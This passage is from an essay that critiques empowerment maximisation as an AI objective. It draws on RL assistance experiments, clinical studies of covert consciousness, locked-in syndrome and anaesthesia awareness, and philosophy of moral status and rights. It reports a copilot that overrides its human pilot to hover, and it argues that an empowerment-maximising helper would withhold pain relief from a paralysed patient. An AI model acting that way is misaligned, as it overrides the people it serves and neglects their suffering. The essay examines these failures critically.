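| Never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |

The pilot that never does anything is the closest these experiments come to a person with no capacity to act, and it did slightly better with the bonus. This is weak evidence that an empowering AI helps such people, because the bonus did not depend on the pilot's abilities. Du and colleagues calculated it by simulating ten random flights from the lander's current position and measuring how widely the end points spread, so it can be just as high for a pilot that cannot press a button. The true empowerment of such a pilot is zero everywhere, so a bonus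 based on it would have given the copilot no incentive beyond the ordinary one.

So the extra 3.8 percentage points, if they are more than chance, came from making the lander easier for anyone to control. That can help a passenger, and it could help a patient in a wheelchair that somebody else steers. This protection is a side effect, and it was weak in this case, since the lander still failed nine times out of ten.

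Twenty people then played the game with both copilots, fifty rounds each. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also rated their control higher with the bonus, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked.

When Du and colleagues set the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a lander in the air can still go to many places, while one on the ground has finished. A commenter on Cannell's essay took this as evidence that maximising empowerment is unsafe. Cannell replied that the game is too short. He argued that if the fuel could run out, a crash was fatal and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, then landing would maximise empowerment. He is probably right about that lander, but his answer depends on the years after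 landing, and a dying patient who wants to stop treatment and go home does not have years left.

Other experiments show similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to maximise the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The leader could move in every test. When the helper looked far enough ahead, it held a door open by standing on a switch that the leader could not use. When the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, a helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer options inside, but one with a longer horizon kept clear. In a game of tag, three helpers trained this way protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's own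 reward.

Their main measure of choice would also give odd results on a ward. It is the entropy of the leader's future state, H(S), without subtracting the part that the leader does not control. That subtraction makes no difference when nothing happens by chance. But the motionless patient, with eight equally likely versions of the next hour, four of them painful, scores 3 bits instead of 0. Pain relief that rules out the four painful versions lowers the score to 2, so a helper maximising this measure would have a reason to withhold it.

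*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* changes the definition differently. Its "effective empowerment" measures how much information a person's actions carry about the future given how that person actually behaves, without searching for the best lottery. This makes the quantity much easier to learn from data, but it also gives more people a score of zero. Anyone whose behaviour is completely predictable scores zero, however well they can move. A patient so severely depressed that they lie still all day would, while they remained that way, score the same as a patient with total paralysis.

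The paper also proves that, under its assumptions and over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward, which reflects how well they achieve their goals, is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. When effective empowerment is zero bits, this lower bound is also zero, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that a person's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which on a ward means treating agony as just as likely a goal as comfort.

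The experiments used only simulated people. In the cooking game Overcooked, the simulated cook had learned by imitation, and the assistant passed ingredients and dishes. The team scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen, against 69.3 when the assistant acted at random and 5.1 when it used the method from the Lunar Lander study. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead respects their choices, but the assistant cannot do this for a cook who is unable to start anything.

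*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) used the handicap that most resembles a real disability. It paired a coding assistant with a simulated programmer, itself a language model, that could write at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn. The method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained simply to continue the text. In a study with 18 human programmers, 78% preferred the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions than an untrained model limited to short completions (about 208 per person against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%).

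An assistant that fills in the predictable words and stops at each real choice could greatly help someone who types by moving their eyes. The study did not test this, and the person still has to be able to write. In the paper's model, the human takes a turn by accepting or rejecting the suggestion and adding some text, or by declaring the program finished, so a person who can do none of these things cannot take a turn.

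## What is known about people who feel but cannot act?

Some people who cannot respond are awake and following the conversation. Doctors have found them among brain-injured patients diagnosed as unconscious, people with near-total paralysis, and patients on operating tables. There is strong evidence that people can keep having experiences after losing the ability to act. How often this happens is much less certain, partly because doctors usually check whether someone is conscious by asking them to do something. There is a similar question about whether newborn babies, who can do very little, have experiences.

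### What the diagnoses mean

Neurologists classify patients with severe brain injuries mainly by their behaviour.

- In a coma, the patient's eyes stay closed, nobody can wake them, and they show no sign of awareness.
- In unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, the patient opens their eyes and has periods of sleep and waking, but still shows no sign of awareness.
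- In a minimally conscious state, the patient shows small but definite signs of awareness. Doctors add "minus" if the patient does something like follow a moving object with their eyes but does not obey commands, and "plus" if the patient obeys commands or says intelligible words.
- In locked-in syndrome, the patient is fully conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. Patients with the classic form can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The incomplete form leaves some other voluntary movement, and the total form leaves none, not even of the eyes.
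- In covert consciousness, the patient does not obey commands at the bedside, but a brain recording shows them doing what someone asked. Many researchers call this cognitive motor dissociation. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, an international panel of 96 experts preferred the term "covert awareness".

A patient in a coma, a patient with total locked-in syndrome and a covertly conscious patient without special equipment all have zero or nearly zero empowerment. One may be experiencing nothing, while another may be listening to the doctors discuss whether to switch off the ventilator.

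### Obeying commands in a scanner

The best-known early case is a 23-year-old woman whom Adrian Owen and colleagues described in 2006. Five months after a traumatic brain injury, she was still in a vegetative state. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home while a functional MRI scanner tracked blood flow in her brain. The two requests increased blood flow in different regions, in a pattern resembling that of healthy volunteers.

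In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues turned these two tasks into a code. They told a patient to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking through a house for "no", and he correctly answered simple questions about his life. He could already imagine tennis, but doing so had no effect on the world until somebody read the scan. Under the empowerment formula, the scanner and the people reading it raised his score from about zero to at most 1 bit every few minutes.

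Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, measured how common such patients are. They pooled data on 353 adults from six centres, tested with functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly obey commands, 60 (25%) obeyed them in at least one of the brain tests. The 241 include patients in the minimally conscious state minus, who already show signs of awareness. Among the 140 patients diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) obeyed commands in a brain test. The "1 in 4" that *Can she hear me?* gives for patients with unresponsive wakefulness is therefore a little higher than this study found.

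Covert responses appeared in 39 of 108 unresponsive patients with traumatic injuries, but in only 4 of 45 whose brains had lost oxygen, for example because the heart had stopped.

The tests also miss many conscious people. The same study included 112 patients who obeyed commands at the bedside or could speak, and only 43 of them (38%) passed a brain test. To pass, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep doing the task for several minutes. A patient can be in pain while unable to do any of this, so failing is poor evidence that someone feels nothing. Measures of the complexity of brain activity avoid this problem because the patient doesn't have to cooperate.

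These tests can also give false alarms, which researchers had not measured across methods until recently. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms Recorded*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings of patients whom nobody had asked to do anything, so every positive result was false. Seven of the analyses flagged between 0 and 6.9% of the patients. The other three flagged 14 to 23%, and 12 to 27% of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. One of the three, published in 2011, is among the methods that Bodien and colleagues cite for their centres. It gave false alarms because it treated overlapping slices of the same recording as independent evidence. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, it falsely flagged only 0.8% of new patients and still detected 93% of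 sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

Because of these errors, the true share of unresponsive patients who were following commands could be far above or far below the 25% who passed the brain test. As a rough calculation, suppose that covertly conscious patients pass as often as people who visibly obey commands, about 38% of the time. The true share would then be about 65% if there were no false alarms, about 60% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 10% with a rate of 23%. The last figure is too pessimistic, because it applies the false-alarm rate of the worst EEG analysis to everyone, including the patients who had only an MRI scan.

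The rate is also hard to generalise. It ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and the MRI and EEG results hardly agreed beyond chance. Most patients had survived for months and reached a specialist hospital, so they do not represent everyone who is unresponsive after a brain injury. Some of the 181 patients who failed were probably awake and others probably had no experiences at all, but the tests cannot distinguish the two groups. For patients with no experiences, a score of zero would not hide any suffering.

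### Asking people who are locked in

Locked-in patients who can blink or move their eyes can describe their own lives. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and received 91 replies, 65 of them complete enough to analyse. Patients rated their wellbeing from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before they became locked in. Forty-seven of them (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which the survey counted as happy. Their median rating was +3, and the median for the other 18 was −4.

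These results probably make life with locked-in syndrome look better than it is. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, members of a patients' association may be better connected than other patients, and most respondents needed a carer's help to answer. Respondents who left the wellbeing questions blank tended to have more pain. Only about half of the patients who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

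The respondents were also less paralysed than the name of the syndrome suggests. Just over half had regained some speech, and 70% could move their limbs a little, which means many would have several bits of empowerment.

Later surveys dealt with some of these problems. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed members of the same association over six years, so their sample may overlap with the earlier survey's. Of the 30 patients who rated their lives both times, 11 gave a higher score the second time and 10 the same score. To rule out influence from carers, Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, had 15 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles) answer by eye-tracker. On a 100-point index of satisfaction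 with the parts of life they cared about most, the patients had a median of 66 and their partners 65.

The most severely affected group was in Poland, where Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 locked-in people with ALS for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*. Eleven rated their lives above 0 on the same −5 to +5 scale, and eight rated them below. All five people with the lowest possible score on a standard scale of physical function reported a positive quality of life. Carers, including partners, judged the patients to be more depressed than the patients said they were.

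Those five people could still act, however. They answered with their eyes, and the physical scale covers abilities such as speaking, walking and breathing but not eye movements. The researchers had to leave out two other people because communication with them was impossible. Every survey of this kind excludes people with total locked-in syndrome, because answering a questionnaire requires at least one working yes-or-no signal.

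In these surveys, wellbeing depends only loosely on how much someone can move. The ability to communicate seems to matter more. In the French survey, patients who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy. In the six-year study, patients who relied on a yes-or-no code gave lower ratings than other patients, though this difference disappeared once Rousseau and colleagues adjusted for suicidal thoughts. So empowerment tracks something these patients care about, at least while they still have some of it.

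In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents reported pain, and most of those 25 did not tell clinical staff. They could communicate well enough to complete a survey, but that had not been enough to make their pain known to the people who could treat it.

### Awake under anaesthesia

A general anaesthetic is usually a mixture of drugs. One makes the patient unconscious and another dulls pain. A third, the muscle relaxant, paralyses the patient so that the surgeon can work, but it neither removes consciousness nor relieves pain. If the first drug is too weak, the patient can be awake and unable to show it.

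The isolated forearm technique can reveal whether a patient paralysed for surgery is conscious. Before injecting the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug out of the hand, so that a conscious patient can squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked. Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used the technique on 260 adults at six hospitals, just after doctors had placed a breathing tube. Twelve patients (4.6%) squeezed on command, and five of them signalled with a second squeeze that they were in pain. None of the patients questioned afterwards remembered anything from the operation.

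Older studies found much higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. Without the 260 patients from the 2017 study, the rate in the other 21 studies is 44%. Many of those 21 studies were small, several deliberately used light anaesthesia, and only seven of all 22 were randomised trials. The 5% figure is closer to routine practice, although Sanders and colleagues consider it conservative.

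Far fewer patients report being awake. In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, a national audit in the United Kingdom, Cook and Pandit estimated one report of accidental awareness for every 8,000 or so anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant, and one for every 136,000 without. Reports leave out patients who forget the experience, think it too trivial to mention, or find it too painful to discuss. When researchers interview patients after surgery instead of waiting for them to come forward, they find awareness in one or two per thousand.

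The 17-fold difference between the two groups has at least two explanations. The simpler one is that a patient who has not had a muscle relaxant will move, and the anaesthetist will see this and give more anaesthetic. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) suggests that paralysis itself also rouses the brain, because the brain sends signals to move and gets no feedback that the body has moved.

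Pandit also doubts that a squeeze of the free hand proves consciousness in the ordinary sense. Patients rarely move that hand unless somebody speaks to them, even while the surgeon is cutting. In two trials with 300 unparalysed patients under similarly light anaesthesia, none obeyed a command. His caution is fair for seven of the twelve patients in the 2017 study, but it is harder to apply to the five who understood a question about pain and answered it.

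Patients who remember waking up paralysed often find the paralysis worse than the pain. According to Pandit, they recognised the pain, but being unable to move was new to them, and some felt entombed and later developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Losing the ability to act can therefore be a terrible experience in itself, and an AI that tried to protect people's empowerment would be right to take this into account. But a patient who is properly asleep and one who is awake and paralysed next to a machine that does not respond to them both have zero bits of empowerment, so the score does not distinguish a person who is having this experience from one who is not.

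### Newborn babies

Doctors once operated on many newborns without adequate anaesthesia. In the 1980s, according to *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, 77% of newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received either a muscle relaxant alone or one combined with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The relaxant alone stopped babies from crying or pulling away but did not dull any pain they could feel.

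*Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* attributes the withholding of pain relief from newborns to a belief that they could not feel pain, whereas *Fetal Pain* notes that many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that newborns were insensitive to pain. Both motives may well have contributed.

Change came partly through a trial by Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues in 16 premature babies having this operation. All received nitrous oxide, and some also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. Those without fentanyl had higher stress hormone levels for up to 24 hours, needed more help with breathing afterwards and had more complications. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives equal credit to Jill Lawson, who campaigned after her premature son Jeffrey died. Surgeons had performed open-heart surgery on him without anaesthesia.

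The trial is useful because its evidence did not depend on anything the babies did. The body releases stress hormones in response to injury, and a muscle relaxant doesn't prevent this. The hormones don't prove that the babies felt pain, though, because the body can release them without awareness.

*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) compared brain activity in newborns and adults during a brief painful stimulus. The newborns had activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions active in the adults. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help give pain its emotional weight. In a commentary, *How do babies feel pain?*, Ranger and Grunau (2015) ask whether a baby's reactions are reflexes or consciously felt pain. The overlap makes felt pain more likely but does not settle the question, since many of the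 same regions also respond to loud noises and other sudden events.

Babies also notice their own influence early. In experiments that the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier began in the 1960s, a researcher tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile over the cot, so that each kick shook it. Within minutes, babies of two or three months kicked far more often than before. When the researcher moved the mobile regardless of what the baby did, the kicking did not increase in the same way. In the formula, the ribbon gives the baby up to 1 bit at each moment when it can kick or lie still, and babies act as if they enjoy having that influence.

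This is some of the best evidence that empowerment measures something people want from the start of life. But although untying the ribbon removes the baby's bit of empowerment, a needle in the heel still hurts just as much.

### Restoring speech with an implant

Brain–computer interfaces allow a cleaner comparison because they change a person's capacity to act while leaving almost everything else about that person the same. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, and software translates the recorded signals into text, speech or cursor movements.

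| Person | Before the implant | With the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Man with ALS who could no longer answer with his eyes (2022) | No reliable communication | About 1 letter a minute |
| Woman 18 years after a brainstem stroke (2023) | About 14 words a minute | 78 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong |
| Man with ALS and severely slurred speech (2024) | 6 or 7 words a minute | About 32 words a minute, 97.5% of them right |

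The woman took part in a study by Sean Metzger, Edward Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. She normally typed by making small head movements. The implant let her communicate by attempting to speak, and software recognised the words from a vocabulary of 1,024.

To turn her results into bits, suppose that each of the 1,024 words is equally likely and that a wrong word is equally likely to be any of the others. Then each word carries

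log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (N − 1)) bits,

where N is the size of the vocabulary and P is the probability that the software gets the word right. With N = 1,024 and P = 0.75, this comes to about 6.7 bits. At 78 words a minute, she could send about 520 bits a minute. If her old device made no mistakes and she used the same vocabulary, each word carried log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and she could send 140 bits a minute. Her capacity rose about 3.7 times.

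These figures are rough. The calculation assumes she can send random strings of words, but the software relied on patterns in English to predict likely sentences, so it would do worse on random strings. Her old device, on the other hand, let her spell words outside the 1,024. The change is large under any reasonable set of assumptions.

On the same assumptions, a nurse who talks at 150 words a minute can send 1,500 bits a minute. If bits measured how much a person counts, the woman would have counted for about a tenth as much as the nurse before the operation, about a third as much after it, and a tenth again whenever somebody unplugged the equipment. Nobody involved in her care would have thought so. The implant made it easier to learn what she wanted, and it may have given her new things to want, such as a longer conversation with her husband, but it did not change how much her pain mattered.

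The man in the first row began with no ability to communicate, or as close to none as doctors can establish. Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues implanted electrodes after his disease had taken away the eye movements he used to communicate. He learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing the activity of nerve cells in his brain, and used the tone to choose letters. At one character a minute, with about 30 to choose from, he could communicate roughly 5 bits a minute.

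This result needs more caution than the other two. It comes from one patient, who produced nothing intelligible on many days, and a journal had earlier retracted a paper in which two of the same researchers reported yes-or-no answers from similar patients. If it holds up, it is one of the very few reports from someone in the condition that the surveys leave out. He spelled out requests for particular food, instructions about his care and a message to his young son. He very likely cared about these things before the implant worked.

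## Does moral status depend on being able to act?

Hardly any philosopher thinks moral status depends on being able to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, no serious philosopher argues that people who cannot see, hear or use their legs have lower moral status than anyone else. Philosophers do disagree about whether moral status comes from feeling, reason, choice or belonging, and the answer affects how bad it is for an AI to overlook people who cannot act.

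Four patients help to separate the views:

- a healthy newborn, who gets up to 1 bit of empowerment from crying
- an adult who is conscious but completely paralysed, with 0 bits
- an adult under a general anaesthetic, with 0 bits until they wake
- an adult who has permanently lost consciousness, with 0 bits

Most non-philosophers would give the newborn, the paralysed adult and the anaesthetised adult what philosophers call full moral status. This status includes a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer and, on some accounts, strong reasons to help it and treat it fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, people disagree about humans who are incapable of consciousness.

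### Feeling

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer illustrates this idea by comparing a stone with a mouse. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does it no wrong, because nothing he does can make it worse off. A mouse would suffer if he kicked it, so it has an interest in not being kicked. Singer concludes that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.

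On Singer's view, equally bad pain counts the same whether a newborn, a surgeon or someone who cannot move feels it. An anaesthetised adult feels nothing during an operation but still has interests beyond it, such as waking up and going home. A permanently unconscious adult will never feel anything again, so nothing can now go well or badly for them in Singer's sense.

Singer thinks killing is especially wrong when the victim wants to go on living. Because a newborn has no idea of its own future, he concludes that killing one is less serious than killing an adult. Most people find this conclusion appalling, and some philosophers take it as a reason to reject his view. But even Singer doesn't think that a newborn's pain matters less than an adult's. *Suffering and Moral Status* describes a similar distinction made by people who give foetuses and animals a lower status than persons. They typically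 infer that killing a foetus or an animal is easier to justify, but many of them hold that the reason not to make it suffer is just as strong. So philosophers who rank beings differently come closest to agreeing about pain, which the empowerment formula leaves out.

A defender of empowerment could answer that the AI does give everyone equal status, because it weights each person's bits equally and the paralysed adult gains nothing only because the AI cannot increase hers. This defence has some merit because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral status explains, a stronger reason to help one being than another does not prove that the first has higher status. We may have more reason to save a human than a rabbit simply because the human has more to lose. But the defence works only if the AI has counted everything that each patient stands to gain, and pain relief is a gain for the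 paralysed adult. If the AI records all her interests as zero, giving them full weight has the same effect as giving them none.

### Reason

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that rational beings have dignity, a worth that nothing else can replace, because they can govern themselves by moral principles. He separated willing from achieving. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that a good will that accomplished nothing, however hard it tried, would still shine like a jewel. A person with such a will could have zero empowerment, so Kant's dignity belongs to the paralysed adult as much as to anybody.

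Neither the anaesthetised adult nor the newborn is reasoning, and the newborn never has. Modern Kantians usually say that moral status depends on the capacity to reason, whether or not someone is using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* defines a capacity as something a person could do given the opportunity and the right circumstances, even if they can't do it now. This definition covers the anaesthetised adult, who will be able to reason again when the drug wears off.

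Unlike the capacity to reason, channel capacity depends on everything between the person and the result, such as muscles, cables and whether a nurse is listening, though neither depends on what the person happens to do. The man with ALS who lost his eye movements kept his capacity to reason but lost nearly all his channel capacity, and a brain implant restored a little of it. Kant's argument therefore does not support measuring people by their empowerment.

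A Kantian can include newborns by appealing to potential, since a healthy baby will one day reason. (Kant himself held that parents owe a child care because it is a person they brought into the world without its consent.) But the potential to gain a status does not normally bring the rights that go with it. A crown prince, for example, cannot yet sign laws. The appeal to potential also leaves out children born with brain damage so severe that they will never reason.

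A broader reply is that moral status depends on the kind of being someone is. Hershenov, in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*, argues that humans are a kind whose healthy life includes reason and deep affection, so any human who misses out on that life has lost something of great value. He imagines a scarce serum that could either heal brain-damaged adults or turn healthy kittens into persons. He expects us to give it to the adults, and thinks only a view based on kinds explains why. On his account all four patients have full status. The usual objection is that it seems strange to base how we treat an individual on abilities that are typical of their group but that they lack. Hershenov replies, in effect, that health sets a standard for each individual, so a human without reason is worse off in a way that a kitten without reason isn't.

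Hershenov also criticises the American philosopher David Velleman, who bases dignity on a person's actual rationality and holds that a person's interests matter only because the person does. Hershenov objects that if dementia destroys that rationality, Velleman has no weighty reason to cure the patient. The objection does not apply to empowerment when a cure would arrive within the AI's horizon, unless the AI counts only people who already have some capacity, as in Jacob Cannell's suggestion that an AI recognise agents by their power over the future.

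### The argument from marginal cases

Both Singer's followers and his critics have spent decades on one argument about reason and status:

1. If full moral status depends on having enough of some mental ability, such as reason, then every being with that much of it has full status.
2. Some humans, such as infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, have no more of the ability than some animals do.
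3. So either those humans lack full status or those animals have it too.

Singer compares animals with people who have severe cognitive disabilities to argue for treating animals much better. Many people accept painful and often lethal experiments on monkeys if the expected benefit to human health is large enough. Researchers are not allowed to do the same to a person with a severe cognitive disability, even one who understands no more about the experiment than the monkey does.

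Some philosophers reject both of the argument's conclusions. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue in the style of G. E. Moore, who held that he was surer of having two hands than of any argument against it. They say we are surer that all humans are equals than of the premises used to deny it. Their critics answer that people have been just as sure of things that turned out to be prejudices. Other philosophers accept the argument's steps but look for a basis for moral status that every human shares, such as belonging to a rational kind.

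On a stricter view, only a being that others can hold to moral demands can make moral demands on others, which excludes every infant. Tom Regan, an American defender of animal rights, separated having moral claims on others from being answerable to them. As *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* (2022) explains his terms, a being that cannot deliberate about right and wrong deserves no blame even when it does serious harm. That does not mean others may harm it.

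If empowerment replaced reason in the argument from marginal cases, the "marginal" humans would include a lawyer with ALS and anyone under general anaesthesia. A thermostat would have higher moral status than they do, because it can affect its surroundings. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the properties philosophers propose come in degrees, so a theory has to justify the level at which status begins. No level works for empowerment, because any threshold above zero excludes a completely paralysed adult, while a threshold of zero includes stones.

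### Belonging

Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, thinks moral status does not depend on an individual's abilities. In a 2005 article she argues that being human matters because humans share a form of life, including hopes, fears and ways of knowing one another. In earlier work she observes that everyone is some mother's child, and that we fail the mother as well as the child when we treat the child as worthless. Her account clearly includes the newborn, the paralysed adult and the anaesthetised adult. It probably also includes the permanently unconscious adult, who is still somebody's daughter or son.

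It is hard to say what sharing a form of life requires. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, object that if it requires actually taking part, with help from others where necessary, then people who need help but get none have no status, and those who get help could lose their status whenever their helpers left. If it requires very little, many pets would qualify. Kittay can avoid the first problem by basing status on the relationship, since a woman doesn't stop being someone's daughter when her mother stops visiting. She then has to explain why an unloved orphan or an unknown foundling counts as much as anyone, and why a relationship between two people should create obligations for a stranger.

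The first problem is more extreme for empowerment, because the woman with the speech implant lost most of her capacity to act whenever someone unplugged the equipment.

### Goals without feelings

Some recent writers, mostly thinking about artificial minds, argue that a being with goals can matter even if it feels nothing. One of their arguments is that you would respect a stranger's wishes even if you could make him happier by overriding them, so you already value something other than his feelings. It is then unclear why a being with wishes but no feelings should not matter at all. A common reply is that wishes matter because somebody experiences their fulfilment or frustration. Another is that if a machine only wants to make paperclips, that gives nobody a reason to help it make them.

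The view that moral status depends on agency sounds closest to empowerment, but having goals is different from having the power to achieve them. The paralysed adult's inability to stop her pain does not make her want it to stop any less. The anaesthetised adult still has plans for next week, and a newborn arguably has simple goals, such as warmth and milk. Only the permanently unconscious adult has none, apart from wishes formed earlier. Empowerment, by contrast, is deliberately defined without reference to goals. Most people who defend the agency view treat goals as one basis for moral status among several, so they do not exclude anyone who can feel.

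### Rights as control over other people's duties

The closest precedent for the empowerment problem comes from legal philosophy, where a similar dispute has gone on for decades.

If you lend a friend £100, the friend has a duty to repay you, and you can insist on the money or let the friend off. According to the will theory of rights, whose best-known defender was the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, your right consists in this control over your friend's duty. According to the interest theory, you have a right because the duty protects something that is good for you. In Joseph Raz's version, someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a ground for holding another person to be under a duty.

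The will theory has the awkward result that babies have no rights, because they cannot insist that others do their duties or release them from those duties. Hart accepted this in a 1955 essay, writing that we ought not to ill-treat babies but that saying they have a right to good treatment makes "an idle use" of the word. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, used the same result as an objection to the theory in a 1976 essay, which Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. MacCormick started from the claim that every child has, from birth, a right to care, nurture and, if possible, love, and he regarded anyone who denied it as morally blind. Each step of his argument also applies to empowerment.

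| Step | Will theory of rights | Empowerment as an AI's only objective |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Every newborn has a right to care | A paralysed adult's pain is a reason to relieve it |
| Theory | A right is control over someone else's duty | The reason to help someone is to increase their control over what they later perceive |
| Fact | A newborn controls nobody's duty | Relieving the pain increases nobody's control |
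| Result | The newborn has no right to care | The AI has no reason to relieve the pain |
| Conclusion | Reject the theory | Reject the objective |

The control in the will theory is over a duty, though, which is not the same as being able to control somebody physically, according to course notes on Hart from Pomona College. If the paralysed adult had lent someone £100 before her illness, a will theorist could say that she still holds the power to cancel the debt and merely has no means of using it. Her empowerment is still zero. The newborn has no rights on the will theory but has up to 1 bit of empowerment from crying.

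A will theorist may also keep the theory and conclude that children have no rights. Carl Wellman accepted this, but admitted that it had put him through an intellectual and emotional crisis. Similarly, someone might insist that empowerment is the right objective and that the paralysed adult's pain is not the AI's concern. This is consistent but much harder to accept, because Hart was only defining the word "right" and thought that adults have duties to babies whether or not babies have rights.

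The most common defence of the will theory is that rights are only one part of morality, and that we can protect babies through duties that don't correspond to any right. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, doubts that this is enough even in law. Suppose Gilly injures baby Sam and has to pay £5,000. If Sam had no right that she violated, it is hard to explain why she owes compensation, and why she owes it to him.

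The defence is even weaker for empowerment, because an AI whose only objective is empowerment has no other part of morality to fall back on. Its designers can give it duties that do not depend on anyone's empowerment, such as a nursing robot's duty to relieve pain, but then they have conceded MacCormick's point.

### Can a guardian hold the options?

Hart later softened his position, writing in 1982 that infants can have legal rights if representatives exercise the powers for them. He argued that the powers still belong to the child because what the representative may do depends on what the child could have done as a competent adult, and because the child takes over the powers on reaching adulthood without anyone having to transfer them.

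An AI's designers could copy this by counting the options a guardian holds on a patient's behalf as the patient's own. This would suit the anaesthetised adult well, because she will make her own decisions again in a few hours and could tell her guardian before the operation what she wanted. It would also help the paralysed adult if somebody knows her well.

MacCormick explains why the newborn is the difficult case. The guardian is usually the parent, who also has the duty of care, so letting the guardian waive that duty on the baby's behalf would defeat its purpose. MacCormick sees no reason why anyone should have the power to waive it. Courts and social workers can move a neglected child to other carers, but he points out that this gets somebody else to carry out the duty without releasing the parent, who may still face punishment. If the child needs more care, the officials must provide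 it.

Bits are badly suited to a duty like that. If the AI credits the baby with the parent's options, the baby gets 1 bit when the parent can either feed it or not. If the neighbours, the law and the AI together make sure the baby is fed whatever the parent does, the baby's score falls to zero, just as better nursing lowered the parent's score in the example of the sick child. Good parents also choose between good things, such as two kinds of milk, and that choice is worth protecting, but the formula gives it the same 1 bit as the choice between milk and nothing.

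Kurki observes that Hart's second reason does not apply to people who will never be able to choose for themselves, because they will never take over the powers. Their representative can only look after their interests, not carry out their will. Kurki suggests it is then doubtful whether the theory is still about will, and that it would be hard to deny the same rights to pets, which can be the beneficiaries of trusts in many American states. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on children's rights calls it "impossibly hard" to say what even an ordinary child would choose if it could.

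Wasserman and McMahan make a similar point about voting. Adults are free to vote foolishly, but a guardian with a duty to protect someone's interests cannot responsibly cast a foolish vote for them. A guardian can therefore protect the interests of a person who lacks reason or self-awareness, but the guardian's acts are not that person's own, so any bits of empowerment the guardian holds would measure the guardian's freedom.

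Hillel Steiner, another will theorist, asks whether it matters who holds the right, so long as the holder would do the best they could for the child. Kurki's example suggests that it does. If the right belonged to Sam's parent, the £5,000 would be the parent's too. But the law keeps the money separate, so the parent's creditors cannot take it, and requires whoever manages it to use it for Sam. An AI that maximised total empowerment would not have to compensate Sam in particular. If Gilly had left Sam in pain but no less able to do things, the AI could make up for any loss to the total by giving the parent one more option.

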